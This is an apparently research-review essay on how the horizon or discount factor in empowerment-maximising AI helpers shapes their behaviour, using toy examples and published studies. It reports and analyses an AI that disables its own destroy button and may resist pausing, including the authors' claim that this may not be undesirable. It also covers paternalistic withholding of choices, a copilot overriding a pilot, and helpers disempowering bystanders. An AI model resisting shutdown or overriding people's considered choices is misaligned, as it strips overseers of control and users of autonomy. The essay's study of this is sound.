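A measure that ignores replacement would miss this change. Tsiokos notes that his budget condition can give wrong results when the agent replenishes its resources, because it depends only on the starting budget. In this example, it would rule out every sequence in which the agent first earns a coin and then spends it. Five coins would seem to be worth 5.98 bits more than none even at ten steps, so the agent would protect coins it could easily replace.

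Competition can make a replaceable resource scarce. Suppose a rival will take every coin from a shared pile within five steps. An agent that plans to collect coins later will find none, however long its horizon is, so it has a reason to take them now and keep them. A long horizon therefore weakens hoarding most where resources are plentiful and nobody else wants them. It does less to weaken hoarding of scarce or contested resources, such as land, the last of a fuel supply or a limited number of jobs.

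### Does saving serve a person's long-term values?

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, accepts that maximising empowerment means favouring saving over spending, but argues that this drawback is worth accepting. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar things first, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. He argues that the further ahead an agent plans, the more the early parts of good plans resemble one another. An AI system could therefore help people by increasing their empowerment, without a detailed model of their values.

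In the discussion below the essay, Cannell expresses this as a limit. Let V be the unknown value a person places on each state of the world, and P a measure of their power in that state. A planner adds up either V or P over time, discounting later steps by a factor β. Cannell claims that for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises total P becomes approximately the same as the plan that maximises total V as β approaches 1. A person who pursues empowerment today would then also be serving their long-term values, but would give up short-term enjoyment, such as spending $100 on a nice meal.

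Several commenters objected that such a helper would never let people use what it had gathered for them. One, who credited Charlie Steiner with a similar point, expected an AI system with this aim to want people to accumulate resources without spending them, and to prefer living that way. Cannell conceded that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending", but argued that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, spending money on an evening with friends can strengthen social ties. He gave an expensive meal eaten alone at home as an example of a real conflict.

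The conflict in the coin example seems to go further than short-term pleasures. Suppose a person with five coins wants a particular message of five symbols to exist for as long as possible. A patient planner who shares that goal will write the message in the first five steps. A planner that maximises the person's five-step empowerment will never write it, and moving β closer to 1 doesn't change either plan. Both planners would favour collecting five coins, but they would disagree as soon as the person had them. Cannell claims the equivalence only for a wide class of values, but making something lasting out of scarce material is a common goal.

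Another commenter gave examples of people who choose to give up options, such as tourists who take a submarine trip or protesters who let others tie them to a tree. The commenter also mentioned an experiment in which an assistant with a strong empowerment objective kept a simulated lunar lander hovering instead of letting the pilot land. Cannell replied that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon, and that an agent with a longer horizon would land if fuel were limited, running out meant death and the pilot could live for years after landing. This is plausible because hovering burns fuel, whereas the agent with the coins can wait without losing anything. A longer horizon can therefore favour action when waiting uses up resources, but this argument doesn't help in cases where a person can hold a resource indefinitely.

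One of Cannell's two suggestions for reducing the conflict was to match the empowerment measure's discount rate to the person's own, so that the system would give up some long-term options for short-term ones. He warned that doing this too much would weaken the match with long-term values, and his argument depends on that match. The commenter with the submarine example doubted that the time limit would be easy to choose. A short limit would make the system short-sighted, a long one would make it always have people hoard more money, and any fixed limit would produce odd results near the cut-off.

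He preferred his other suggestion, which was to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He thought short-term values would be much easier to model than long-term ones. Learned short-term values would account for the meal, but the message on the tape is a long-term goal that requires spending, so the system would need information about that goal before it could spend the coins.

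## What the horizon changes when a helper maximises a person's empowerment

Cannell has in mind an AI system that acts for someone else. Such a helper's score depends on the person's actions and the states the person can later reach, and the helper is part of the channel that links those actions to those states. If it moves a crate out of a doorway, the person can reach more places, so the person's empowerment rises even if the helper gains nothing.

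In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the score also depends on the helper's own policy, because the helper keeps acting throughout the measurement horizon.

### A crate and a gate

In a constructed example, a person stands in a lobby and can always stay where they are. A crate blocks the door to an office with three closets. In the other direction, a passage three cells long leads to an open gate that is about to lock for good. Beyond the gate is a hall with eleven rooms. The helper has time to clear the crate or wedge the gate open, but not both.

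| Horizon n | Helper clears the crate | Helper wedges the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 places, 1.58 bits | 2 places, 1 bit |
| 2 | 7 places, 2.81 bits | 3 places, 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 8 places, 3 bits | 4 places, 2 bits |
| 4 | 8 places, 3 bits | 5 places, 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 8 places, 3 bits | 16 places, 4 bits |

At horizons of up to four steps, the helper clears the crate, and the person permanently loses access to the hall. At five or more steps, it wedges the gate and leaves the crate in place. The short horizon would be better for someone fetching a coat from a closet, and the long one for someone with a meeting in the hall, but the helper has no information about which goal the person has.

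Suppose the helper can take a second action one step later. With a five-step horizon, it wedges the gate first and then clears the crate, so the person waits one extra step for the office but keeps access to the hall. With a three-step horizon, the order depends on where the helper expects the person to go. If the person stays in the lobby, clearing the crate first gives 3 bits at every step, while wedging the gate first gives 2 bits at the first step and 3 bits after that. Even a very patient helper therefore clears the crate and lets the gate lock. But if the person walks to the end of the passage, their three-step empowerment there is 4 bits with the gate open and 2 bits with it locked. A helper that measures empowerment over a short horizon can therefore protect a distant route, but only if it plans far ahead and correctly predicts that the person will go near that route.

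### Early helpers with a fixed look-ahead

In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested a helper in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The person moved greedily towards a goal that the helper couldn't see, and the helper could move the blocks. The helper estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. They compared it with a helper that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each figure comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

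| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises empowerment | 100% success, 5.24 steps | 100% success, 4.80 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% success, 4.35 steps | 100% success, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% success, 4.35 steps | 50% success, 2.27 steps |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% success, 4.51 steps | 55% success, 3.30 steps |

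Goal inference was faster when it worked, but in the runs where it failed, the helper had put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence about the goal, and neither made further progress. The empowerment helper avoided this because blocking the person's way lowers the helper's score, whatever the goal is.

This task would probably not have revealed an effect of the horizon. A person surrounded by blocks has only one possible position, whether after one step or fifty, so freeing them raises their empowerment at any horizon. It had no equivalent of the gate, where helping with the nearest obstacle makes the person lose something further away.

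Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's inputs but couldn't see the landing site. Its reward combined successful landings with a bonus for the player's control over the craft. True empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the bonus measured how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. Each participant played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the bonus and 17 percent without it. Participants also reported that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

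Du and colleagues tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and used 0.001 in the study. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Cannell attributed this behaviour to a short horizon in his reply to the commenter. The experiment can't confirm his explanation, because the researchers varied the weight and report no comparison of horizons. The game also offers the player nothing to do after landing, so a longer horizon alone might not have made the copilot land.

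In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques used a helper that maximises a simpler quantity, the number of choices open to another agent, called the leader. The helper can estimate this number from the leader's possible states without tracking the leader's actions. In small test scenes, they compared n-step estimates of choice with an estimate of immediate choice. They then trained helpers in three increasingly complex environments and measured success by the leader's reward. The n-step and immediate estimates differ in method as well as look-ahead, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

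### Discounted influence and the helper's patience

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues replaced the fixed number of steps with a discount factor, γ. Their method, ESR, measures the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time, whose distribution depends on γ. This is a form of effective empowerment. The helper maximises a discounted sum of these values. ESR trains a neural network to recognise which future states tend to follow which actions, rather than simulating possible futures.

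Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a harder version of Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than the older method but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR earned significantly more reward, and the older method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

They also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, pairing the helper with a simulated person based on human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with ESR, 69.3 with a random helper and 5.1 with the older method. In another layout, the helper waited until the person had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Filling the fuller pot would presumably have produced a meal sooner, but it would have made the person's choice matter less.

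Myers and colleagues varied the helper's planning horizon in the block grid. They compared their usual helper, which discounted future scores by a factor of 0.9 per step, with a greedy one that considered only the score of its next action. The greedy helper did far worse. This shows that planning further ahead helped, but it doesn't show which measurement horizon is best, because the comparison didn't vary how far ahead the score measures the effects of the person's action.

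They also prove a theorem that links a long horizon to the person's reward. It assumes that every state can eventually follow every other, that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly, and that the person usually but not always picks better actions. For γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is the person's discounted effective empowerment, J is their average reward over all those possible rewards, β measures how reliably they pick good actions, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward.

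This supports long horizons only weakly. The guarantee is a minimum reward, so a helper with a shorter horizon could still produce more. It is also an average over possible goals, so a person with one particular goal could do badly. The proof relies on the person's starting point and current action no longer affecting the far future once their policy is fixed. An action then carries information about the distant state only by revealing something about the person's goal, which affects where they end up. At very long horizons, this kind of effective empowerment may therefore reward a helper more for making the person's goal visible in their actions than for keeping routes open.

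### An assistant that considers the next action

Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied effective empowerment to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. The assistant suggests code, which the programmer accepts or rejects before continuing to type. In theory, the objective is ESR's with γ set to 0, so it covers only the programmer's next action.

To build the training data, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. They kept the longest stretch of the original text whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop. The threshold was about 80 percent in the main simulations and about 6 percent in the user study. A lower threshold makes the assistant write more before handing back control.

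The user study was double-blind and had 18 participants. Each spent 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with the same model without this training, which was limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Seventy-eight percent said they would prefer the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the version without this training. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other version's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from the trained assistant. In simulations with a different language model as the programmer, the trained assistants solved more of 554 competition problems than the alternatives.

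Ellis and colleagues do not compare horizons, and changing γ would not have altered their training data. The exact score measures how much knowing the programmer's next token reduces uncertainty about the later text. Because this is hard to compute, they use an upper bound, the uncertainty about the next token given the text so far, which does not depend on the later text. The method therefore treats choosing a hard-to-guess variable name as influential, even though the name may make no difference to what the program does. The assistant will also learn to write predictable lines for the programmer, including any that commit them to a design that is hard to change a hundred lines later. The study is good evidence for an assistant that stops where the programmer becomes hard to predict, but it is not evidence that looking only one action ahead is enough to protect the programmer's later options.

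### A bystander and a three-step window

So far, only the options of the person the helper serves have counted. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues studied how such a helper affects someone else nearby. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with a user, a bystander and a helper. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one after reaching it. Boxes can block their way, and the helper can move the boxes.

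In all their experiments, the researchers measured empowerment over a three-step horizon on five-by-five grids. They trained helpers in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total three-step empowerment over an episode was lower than with a helper that acted at random.

| What the helper can do | Layouts with disempowerment, helper maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, helper infers the user's goal |
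|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The helpers that maximised the user's empowerment therefore disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts. In one layout, a helper that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Giving the helper more abilities did not always make it worse for the bystander. A helper that could move any box from a distance had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

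Yang and colleagues also trained the helper on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, and the original helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user earned less reward. The sum weights both people equally, but the designer has to choose that weighting as well as the horizon.

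These results don't show whether a longer horizon would raise or lower the rates of disempowerment. From the corner of an empty five-by-five grid, a person can reach only 10 of the 25 cells within three steps. If the helper permanently blocks a passage five steps away, the bystander's score changes only if they come close to it. A short window can also overstate the loss from a short-lived obstacle. A freeze lasts three steps, the same as the window, so a bystander at the start of one has 0 bits of three-step empowerment. With a six-step window, the same bystander would have three free actions left.

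Yang and colleagues define empowerment over all of a person's actions in the window, but their algorithm varies only the first action and then has everyone move at random. On an open grid with four moves and the option to stay, a person's first action carries 2.32 bits of information about their position one step later, but only 0.71 bits after two more random steps. True three-step empowerment there is 4.64 bits. After ten steps, the first action would carry less than 0.2 bits. Lengthening the window in this algorithm would therefore mostly measure how quickly random movement hides the effect of the first step. To test whether a helper protects a later route, researchers would have to let the simulated person choose the later steps too.

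Du, Myers, Ellis, Yang and their colleagues tested four helpers but didn't report a comparison that changed only the measurement horizon. The reversal in the crate-and-gate example follows from the definition of empowerment, but these experiments don't show how often it would happen in practice.

### How often an AI system asks for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham work out mathematically what an AI system would do if it maximised their own measure of human power. The measure counts the goals a person could attain. It uses one discount factor, γ_h, for the person's goals and another, γ_r, for the AI system's planning. They have not yet tested their theoretical results on people or trained systems.

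One result concerns mistaken orders. A person wants the system to do A or B, and each time they give or confirm an order, they say the wrong thing with probability ε. The system commits in advance to act only after hearing the same order k times in a row, including the first. If the person contradicts themselves, the count starts again. Each order or confirmation takes one step. The person's capability to get what they want is then

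C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator is the discounted chance that all k orders are right. The denominator accounts for the chance of a mixed answer, after which the person tries again. With an error rate of 10 percent, the formula gives these values:

| γ_h | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.768 | 0.662 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 2 |
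| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 3 |

Heitzig and Potham give the result for 0.99, where the system asks for one confirmation. The other two rows come from applying their formula. At γ_h = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the goal's value by a tenth, so asking again loses more value than it saves. At 0.999, delay loses so little value that two confirmations are worthwhile. Their approximation for γ_h close to 1, k ≈ ln(1 − γ_h)/ln ε, implies that at this error rate each further 9 in the discount factor adds one confirmation.

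The calculation sets γ_r to 0, so the AI system ignores the person's power at later steps, which removes another reason to delay. Carrying out an order that can't be undone ends the person's ability to change their mind, so a system that gives weight to later power may delay to preserve that ability for longer. This resembles the agent that holds on to its coins, but Heitzig and Potham argue that their system will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal.

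The result doesn't carry over to helpers that maximise channel capacity. According to Heitzig and Potham, such a helper would not take human mistakes into account and so would have no reason to ask for confirmation. If it used a discounted version of the capacity, it would obey at once. A longer horizon therefore makes a helper more careful about mistaken orders only if the measure it maximises includes a model of the person's errors.

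### Protection or paternalism

An AI system that looks further ahead may also withhold dangerous objects. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, "without formal analysis", that if γ_r is above 0, the system will weigh the power a person gains from such an object against the power they would lose if they harmed themselves with it. It would hand the object over only if it believed harm was unlikely.

A made-up example shows how their formula makes this depend on the horizon. Suppose an AI system decides whether to give someone a motorcycle. The person has 3 bits of power at every step with the motorcycle and 2 bits without it. With probability q, an accident at the next step permanently reduces their power to 0 bits. With the simplest parameter settings (η = ρ = 1) and a very long life ahead, the system provides the motorcycle only if q is below 1/(7γ_r).

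| γ_r | Highest accident risk at which the system provides the motorcycle |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Any risk |
| 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

A short-sighted system would hand over the motorcycle even if doing so were certain to ruin the person's life, because it gives almost no weight to what happens afterwards. A far-sighted system would refuse at a risk that some people would knowingly accept. The limit also depends on η, the system's aversion to variation in power over time. If η were 2 instead of 1, the limit at γ_r = 0.99 would fall from 14 percent to about 5 percent.

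Heitzig and Potham also analyse whether the AI system would let itself be switched off. In their model, the person has more power with the system's help than without it, and the system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a pause only interrupts its help, while destruction would end it permanently. The system may disable the pause button too if it expects the person to pause or destroy it too often, or if the person's power depends heavily on its help, so a more useful system would have a stronger reason to resist a pause.

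Discounting suggests that this distinction depends on γ_r. A ten-step pause starting now accounts for 99.9 percent of the system's total weight on the future at γ_r = 0.5, but only 9.6 percent at γ_r = 0.99. A pause would therefore be nearly as bad as destruction for a short-sighted system, while a far-sighted one could easily accept the pause and still have a reason to prevent its own destruction.

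These behaviours could be called protective because people make mistakes and can't always see what they are about to lose. The person in the lobby may not know that the gate is about to lock, and a new rider may underestimate the risk of an accident. In such cases a far-sighted helper preserves options the person would want to keep. Keeping the helper running could also protect the people who rely on it, since someone might otherwise destroy it by accident or out of malice.

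They could be called paternalistic because the helper would do the same even if the person understood the risk and had decided to take it. Neither channel capacity nor Heitzig and Potham's measure includes the person's actual goal, so neither distinguishes a mistake from a considered choice. Myers and colleagues don't want assistants to obstruct decisions such as a couple's choice to have a child, which leaves the couple with far fewer options for where to go on holiday. A helper with a short horizon would barely count the lost options, while one with a long horizon could count years of them.

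Asking a person to confirm a choice is easier to defend than refusing it, because confirming takes only a little time and leaves the decision with them. A helper that withholds the motorcycle or disables the button makes the decision itself. The protective argument is weakest for the destroy button, because it depends on the system correctly estimating its own usefulness. If the system's model of the world were wrong, people might need that button most when the system was most confident that they shouldn't have it.

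Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a system might refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They argue that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the system would refuse only when doing so increased human power as the system measures it. To reduce people's dependence on the system and protect them if it fails, they also suggest making it assume a small, constant chance that it will start acting at random or minimising human power. This assumption might also give a far-sighted system a reason to leave the destroy button working, because the further ahead it looked, the more it would expect people to need the button eventually.

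## Whether any horizon is neutral between values

Whether a helper withholds a motorcycle, asks for confirmation or lets a gate lock can depend on the time horizon its designers chose. The choice would matter less if some horizon were neutral, meaning that it didn't favour people with some goals over people with others. The formula for empowerment contains no goal, so designers can compute it without stating one, but the resulting ranking may still favour some goals over others. Similarly, a library that spends its budget on as many books as possible doesn't have to judge which books are better, but it will serve readers of cheap books best.

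### The case for neutrality

Salge and colleagues write that most people would say owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one, even with no bottle to open. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick and free than imprisoned. They think these preferences have preparedness in common, and they offer empowerment as a way to measure it. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals. They also note that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment.

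A short derivation makes the case more precise. Suppose a person will turn out to want to be in one particular place at step n, and each of the N places in a deterministic world is equally likely to be the one. Their chance of being able to get there from state s is the number of places they can reach, divided by N:

chance of success = 2^E_n(s) / N

Ranking states by E_n is then the same as ranking them by the person's chance of success. No place counts for more than any other, so swapping the names of two places doesn't change the ranking. A designer who knows nothing about a person's goals could reasonably want this kind of neutrality.

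The derivation, however, covers only where the person wants to be, because every goal in it has the same deadline, step n. Someone who needs to be somewhere in one step and someone who has three steps to get there will be better off in different states, and the choice of n determines which of them the ranking serves.

### One step, and what a step is

A one-step horizon is still an arbitrary choice, even though it is the shortest possible and requires knowing only the agent's immediate surroundings. It ignores everything that takes more than one action, and its meaning depends on what designers count as a step.

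Suppose two engineers model both the eight-room hub and the endless tree. The first counts each move as a step, while the second counts three moves as a step, although the agent still chooses each move separately. The second engineer's one-step empowerment is the first engineer's three-step empowerment, so at n = 1 the first ranks the hub higher and the second ranks the tree higher. In general, if a new step contains k old ones, n-step empowerment measured in new steps equals kn-step empowerment measured in old steps.

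Discount factors have the same problem. A γ of 0.95 gives an average look-ahead of 19 seconds with one-second steps and 57 seconds with three-second steps. An engineer who switched to three-second steps would have to lower γ to 0.95³, or about 0.86, to keep the same rate of discounting per second.

Ji and colleagues define a variant of empowerment that counts time in stretches of behaviour. In each stretch, the agent follows one skill until a random time, then picks a new one. The discount factor γ sets the average length of a stretch, and a second factor, β, sets how many stretches the measure covers on average. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.9, for example, the average horizon is nine stretches of 19 steps each, or 171 steps.

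Stating the horizon in seconds would remove the ambiguity about steps, but someone would still have to choose the number of seconds.

### Horizons taken from the world or from a life

An infinite horizon is unaffected by the length of a step, but it doesn't account for how long anything takes. When moves can't be undone, it also favours people who want to keep their options over people who want to use them up.

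A designer could instead derive the horizon from the world, by using the number of steps between the two places furthest apart. But if the agent can wait, and can get from any place to any other, all states have the same empowerment at that horizon. A shorter alternative is the smallest number of steps within which the agent can reach every other place from at least one starting place. In the two-room building with 19 cells, that is four steps, and empowerment is highest at the door.

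This alternative contains a value judgement, which shows up in a less symmetrical building. Suppose a landing opens onto eight closets, each one step away, and a corridor six cells long. The smallest horizon that makes all 15 places reachable from at least one starting place is again four steps.

| Starting place | Places within four steps | Average distance to the other places |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 13 | 2.07 steps |
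| Second cell of the corridor | 15 | 2.64 steps |
| Third cell of the corridor | 15 | 3.14 steps |

Four-step empowerment is higher in the corridor than on the landing, because a person in the corridor can reach even the two most remote cells within four steps. The landing is closer to most cells, though. A four-step horizon therefore favours a person whose goal is in one of the most remote cells over a person with a typical goal, which is defensible but not neutral between values.

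The result also depends on where the designer sets the boundary of the map. Adding a shed ten steps beyond the last cell lengthens the horizon for everyone, including people who will never go there. If some moves are irreversible, the agent can't get from some places to others, so the time to cross the world is undefined.

A person's lifespan seems a more natural limit. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider calculating each person's lifetime power before combining the results across people, with individual discount factors that "could be informed by" life expectancy. Someone with an average of 40 years left would have a γ of about 0.976 per year, and someone with ten years left about 0.909. Power 20 years ahead would then have a weight of 61 percent for the first person and 15 percent for the second.

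Life expectancy is a fact, but using it as the horizon leaves out everything a person wants to happen after their death, such as their children being secure. It also makes a helper change its advice as a person ages, even if what they want stays the same. If each move in the hub and the tree took ten years, a lifetime horizon would rank the tree first for someone with 30 years left and the hub first for the same person ten years later.

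Heitzig and Potham combine power across people first and then across time, partly because this gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which is useful for comparing generations. Their main version therefore applies a single discount factor to everyone's future power, whatever their age.

### Averaging moves the choice into the weights

When two curves cross, averaging over horizons replaces the choice of a horizon with a choice of weights.

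Suppose state s leads state t by a bits at a short horizon, and t leads s by b bits at a long one. The short horizon has weight w and the long one has weight 1 − w. The average for s is higher if wa is greater than (1 − w)b, which means

w > b / (a + b)

Since a and b are both positive, this threshold lies between 0 and 1, so some weights rank s first and others rank t first. Adding more horizons doesn't remove this dependence on the weights, because a designer can still put nearly all the weight on the short horizon or nearly all on the long one.

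The hub has 1.58 bits more empowerment than the tree at n = 1, but the tree has 0.74 bits more at n = 3. In a weighted average of the two horizons, the hub therefore scores higher only if the one-step value gets more than about 32 percent of the weight.

Giving equal weight to every horizon from 1 to N doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on N. The hub wins when N is 3 or less, and the tree wins when N is 4 or more. Infinitely many horizons can't have equal weights that add up to one. If N grows without limit in a world where the curves level off, the average approaches the value at an infinite horizon.

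The result also depends on how the designer spaces the horizons. Suppose two designers both look up to four steps ahead. One gives equal weight to 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, and the tree scores 3.31 bits to the hub's 3.17. The other doubles the horizon each time, giving equal weight to 1, 2 and 4 steps, and the hub scores 3.17 bits to the tree's 3.12.

Whether the hub or the tree scores higher also depends on the unit being averaged. The hub has 9 reachable places at both horizons, while the tree has 3 at one step and 15 at three. If a designer averages places instead of bits, the hub scores higher only when one step gets more than 50 percent of the weight, instead of 32 percent. Averaging places is right for someone who wants to maximise the chance of success when the goal is equally likely to be anywhere and the weights are the probabilities of each deadline. But the designer would then need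 to know how likely each deadline is, which is information about the person's goals.

### Agreement at every horizon

Dominance is a ranking that needs no weights. It prefers s to t only if s has at least as much empowerment as t at every horizon and more at one or more. These are exactly the preferences that all positive weightings share, because if t had more empowerment at any horizon, a weighting that put enough weight on that horizon would rank t above s.

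Several earlier comparisons pass this test, assuming that the agent can wait:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Hub or one of its rooms | Hub |
| Water slides or two locking doors | Slides |
| Ten coins or five, with no way to earn more | Ten coins |
| Workshop or one coin that can only buy a symbol | Workshop |
| Workshop or two coins that can only buy symbols | Unranked |
| Hub or endless tree | Unranked |
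| Clearing the crate or wedging the gate | Unranked |

Dominance leaves every crossing pair unranked, so it gives no guidance when the choice of horizon matters. A helper that used only dominance would have no reason to choose between the crate and the gate, and the gate might lock while the helper did nothing.

Dominance also still depends on the length of a step. The hub is ahead after one or two moves, but with three moves to a step, the designer compares the hub and the tree only after three moves, six moves, nine moves and so on. The tree leads at each of those points, so it dominates.

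Dominance is not neutral between goals either. It means only that one state gives access to at least as many places as another at every horizon, and the place a person wants may not be among them. For example, the hub dominates each of its rooms, but someone who wants to be in a particular room now is better off in that room.

In a finite deterministic world where the agent can wait, a designer can fully test for dominance because the curves stop rising at a known point. In an endless world, or one too large to map, the designer can check only some horizons, and the curves may cross beyond the last one checked.

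### A guarantee for unknown rewards

Ji and colleagues prove a result that comes closer to showing that empowerment helps with any goal. In their setting, an agent has a set of skills it can use from a starting state. It learns how much reward each state gives, then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Adaptation, written J, is the average reward the agent earns this way across all the reward functions it might face.

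The reward prior treats all states alike. It draws each state's reward independently from a bell curve centred on zero, with the same variance for every state. An agent that had to pick its skill before learning the rewards would earn zero on average, so J measures the benefit of being able to choose afterwards. For a world with finitely many states, the theorem is

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

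I is the mutual information between the skill and the future state. If the agent has the best possible set of skills, I is its potential empowerment. The formula measures I in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so every bit guarantees an average reward of about 0.34.

The proof compares one skill with the agent's average behaviour. An agent that can choose does at least as well as the better of these two. The gain from that choice depends on how much the skill's outcomes differ from the average, and mutual information can be large only if skills differ in this way.

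The actual benefit can be much larger than the guarantee. If the agent can always reach either of two places, and the prior covers only those two, the theorem guarantees 0.34 and the agent earns 0.80. With eight places, the theorem guarantees 1.03 and the agent earns 4.03. Ji and colleagues' tests also showed the guarantee becoming looser as the number of destinations grew and tighter as the agent gained control over where it ended up.

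Because the gap varies, a state with a higher guarantee may have lower adaptation. Ji and colleagues call their result "a bound, not a ranking result" and give a counterexample. From one starting state, the agent can reach either of two destinations for certain. From another, it can aim at any of three, but it reaches the one it aimed at only 77 percent of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. Applying their definitions to the destinations gives these values:

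| | Two certain destinations | Three uncertain destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Adaptation | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the first starting state, although the second would earn it more on average.

This example uses a different reward prior for each starting state, with a variance of 2 for each of the two destinations and 3 for each of the three. If all five destinations had rewards with a variance of 1, the first state would also score higher on adaptation, by 0.56 to 0.55. The counterexample would still work under this shared prior if the agent reached its chosen destination from the second state 80 percent of the time instead of 77. The second state would then score higher, by 0.59 to 0.56, with only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

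### When some states matter more

"Treating all states alike" also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Ji and colleagues handle part of this problem by giving each state a share of a reference distribution and setting the variance of that state's reward to one divided by its share. If the designer splits every state in two, each half has half the share and twice the variance, and the distribution of how much reward the agent could collect stays the same.

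But suppose the designer splits only one of two rooms into two states, perhaps because a new sensor can tell its left half from its right. Equal shares for all three states would now give the split room two thirds of the total. Keeping that room at one half would make the three shares unequal. The designer has to decide whether rooms or sensor readings should count equally, and the theorem holds either way.

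Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure, which counts possible goals. Its results can be distorted if the list of goals contains many variations on one goal and only one version of another. They suggest making each state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The count would then depend on how finely the model describes different parts of life.

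People's goals are rarely spread evenly over states. Ji and colleagues show that when the prior is uneven, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where the reward varies least. If the reward doesn't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

They also prove that adaptation can be zero no matter how large empowerment is. An agent that can enter any of 1,024 rooms has close to 10 bits of empowerment when γ is close to 1. If the only uncertainty is about a reward that all the rooms share, learning the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one room over another. For example, someone who only wants to get out of the rain gains nothing from having a choice of 1,024 dry rooms.

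Continuous worlds have a related problem even without an uneven prior. An agent may be able to reach so many distinguishable positions within a tiny region that its empowerment becomes arbitrarily large. But if reward changes smoothly from place to place, all those positions give almost the same reward. Ji and colleagues conclude that their guarantee for finite worlds doesn't extend to these cases.

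These results support a limited kind of neutrality. If a designer has no reason to think that one state matters more than another, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum benefit on average. But this premise is an assumption about what people might want, and it can be badly wrong for a particular person.

The theorem also does not fix the discount factor. Both J and I use the state at the same random time, so measures with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 have guarantees about rewards discounted at 0.5 and 0.95 respectively. In the walled grids where the point of highest empowerment moved with γ, the guarantee applied at both settings. It doesn't determine which setting suits a person, and it doesn't directly apply to someone whose own discount factor differs from the measure's.

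### Stating the values as axioms

Heitzig and Potham make no claim that their time settings are neutral. They list the properties that a measure of human power should have, then prove which formulas satisfy them. Three of these axioms concern time:

- A goal that a person has not yet attained must count for less than one they have, because "goals can become irrelevant over time".
- If two futures begin with the same stretch, removing it must not change which future ranks higher.
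- Between two successive moments with different amounts of power, having the larger amount first must be better. Heitzig and Potham call this impatience.

The second axiom makes power lose the same proportion of its weight with every step, and impatience requires γ_r, the AI system's discount factor, to be below 1. No axiom sets its exact value, so 0.01 and 0.999 are both acceptable. For γ_h, which applies to the person's goals, the axioms don't even determine the formula. Heitzig and Potham say it is more honest to make a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest one. They list both discount factors among the "normative parameters" of their measure.

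Another axiom requires the ranking of two situations to stay the same if all of a person's goals become equally slower to attain. This rules out reversals caused by a uniform delay, but not reversals like the one between the hub and the tree, where some options take longer than others.

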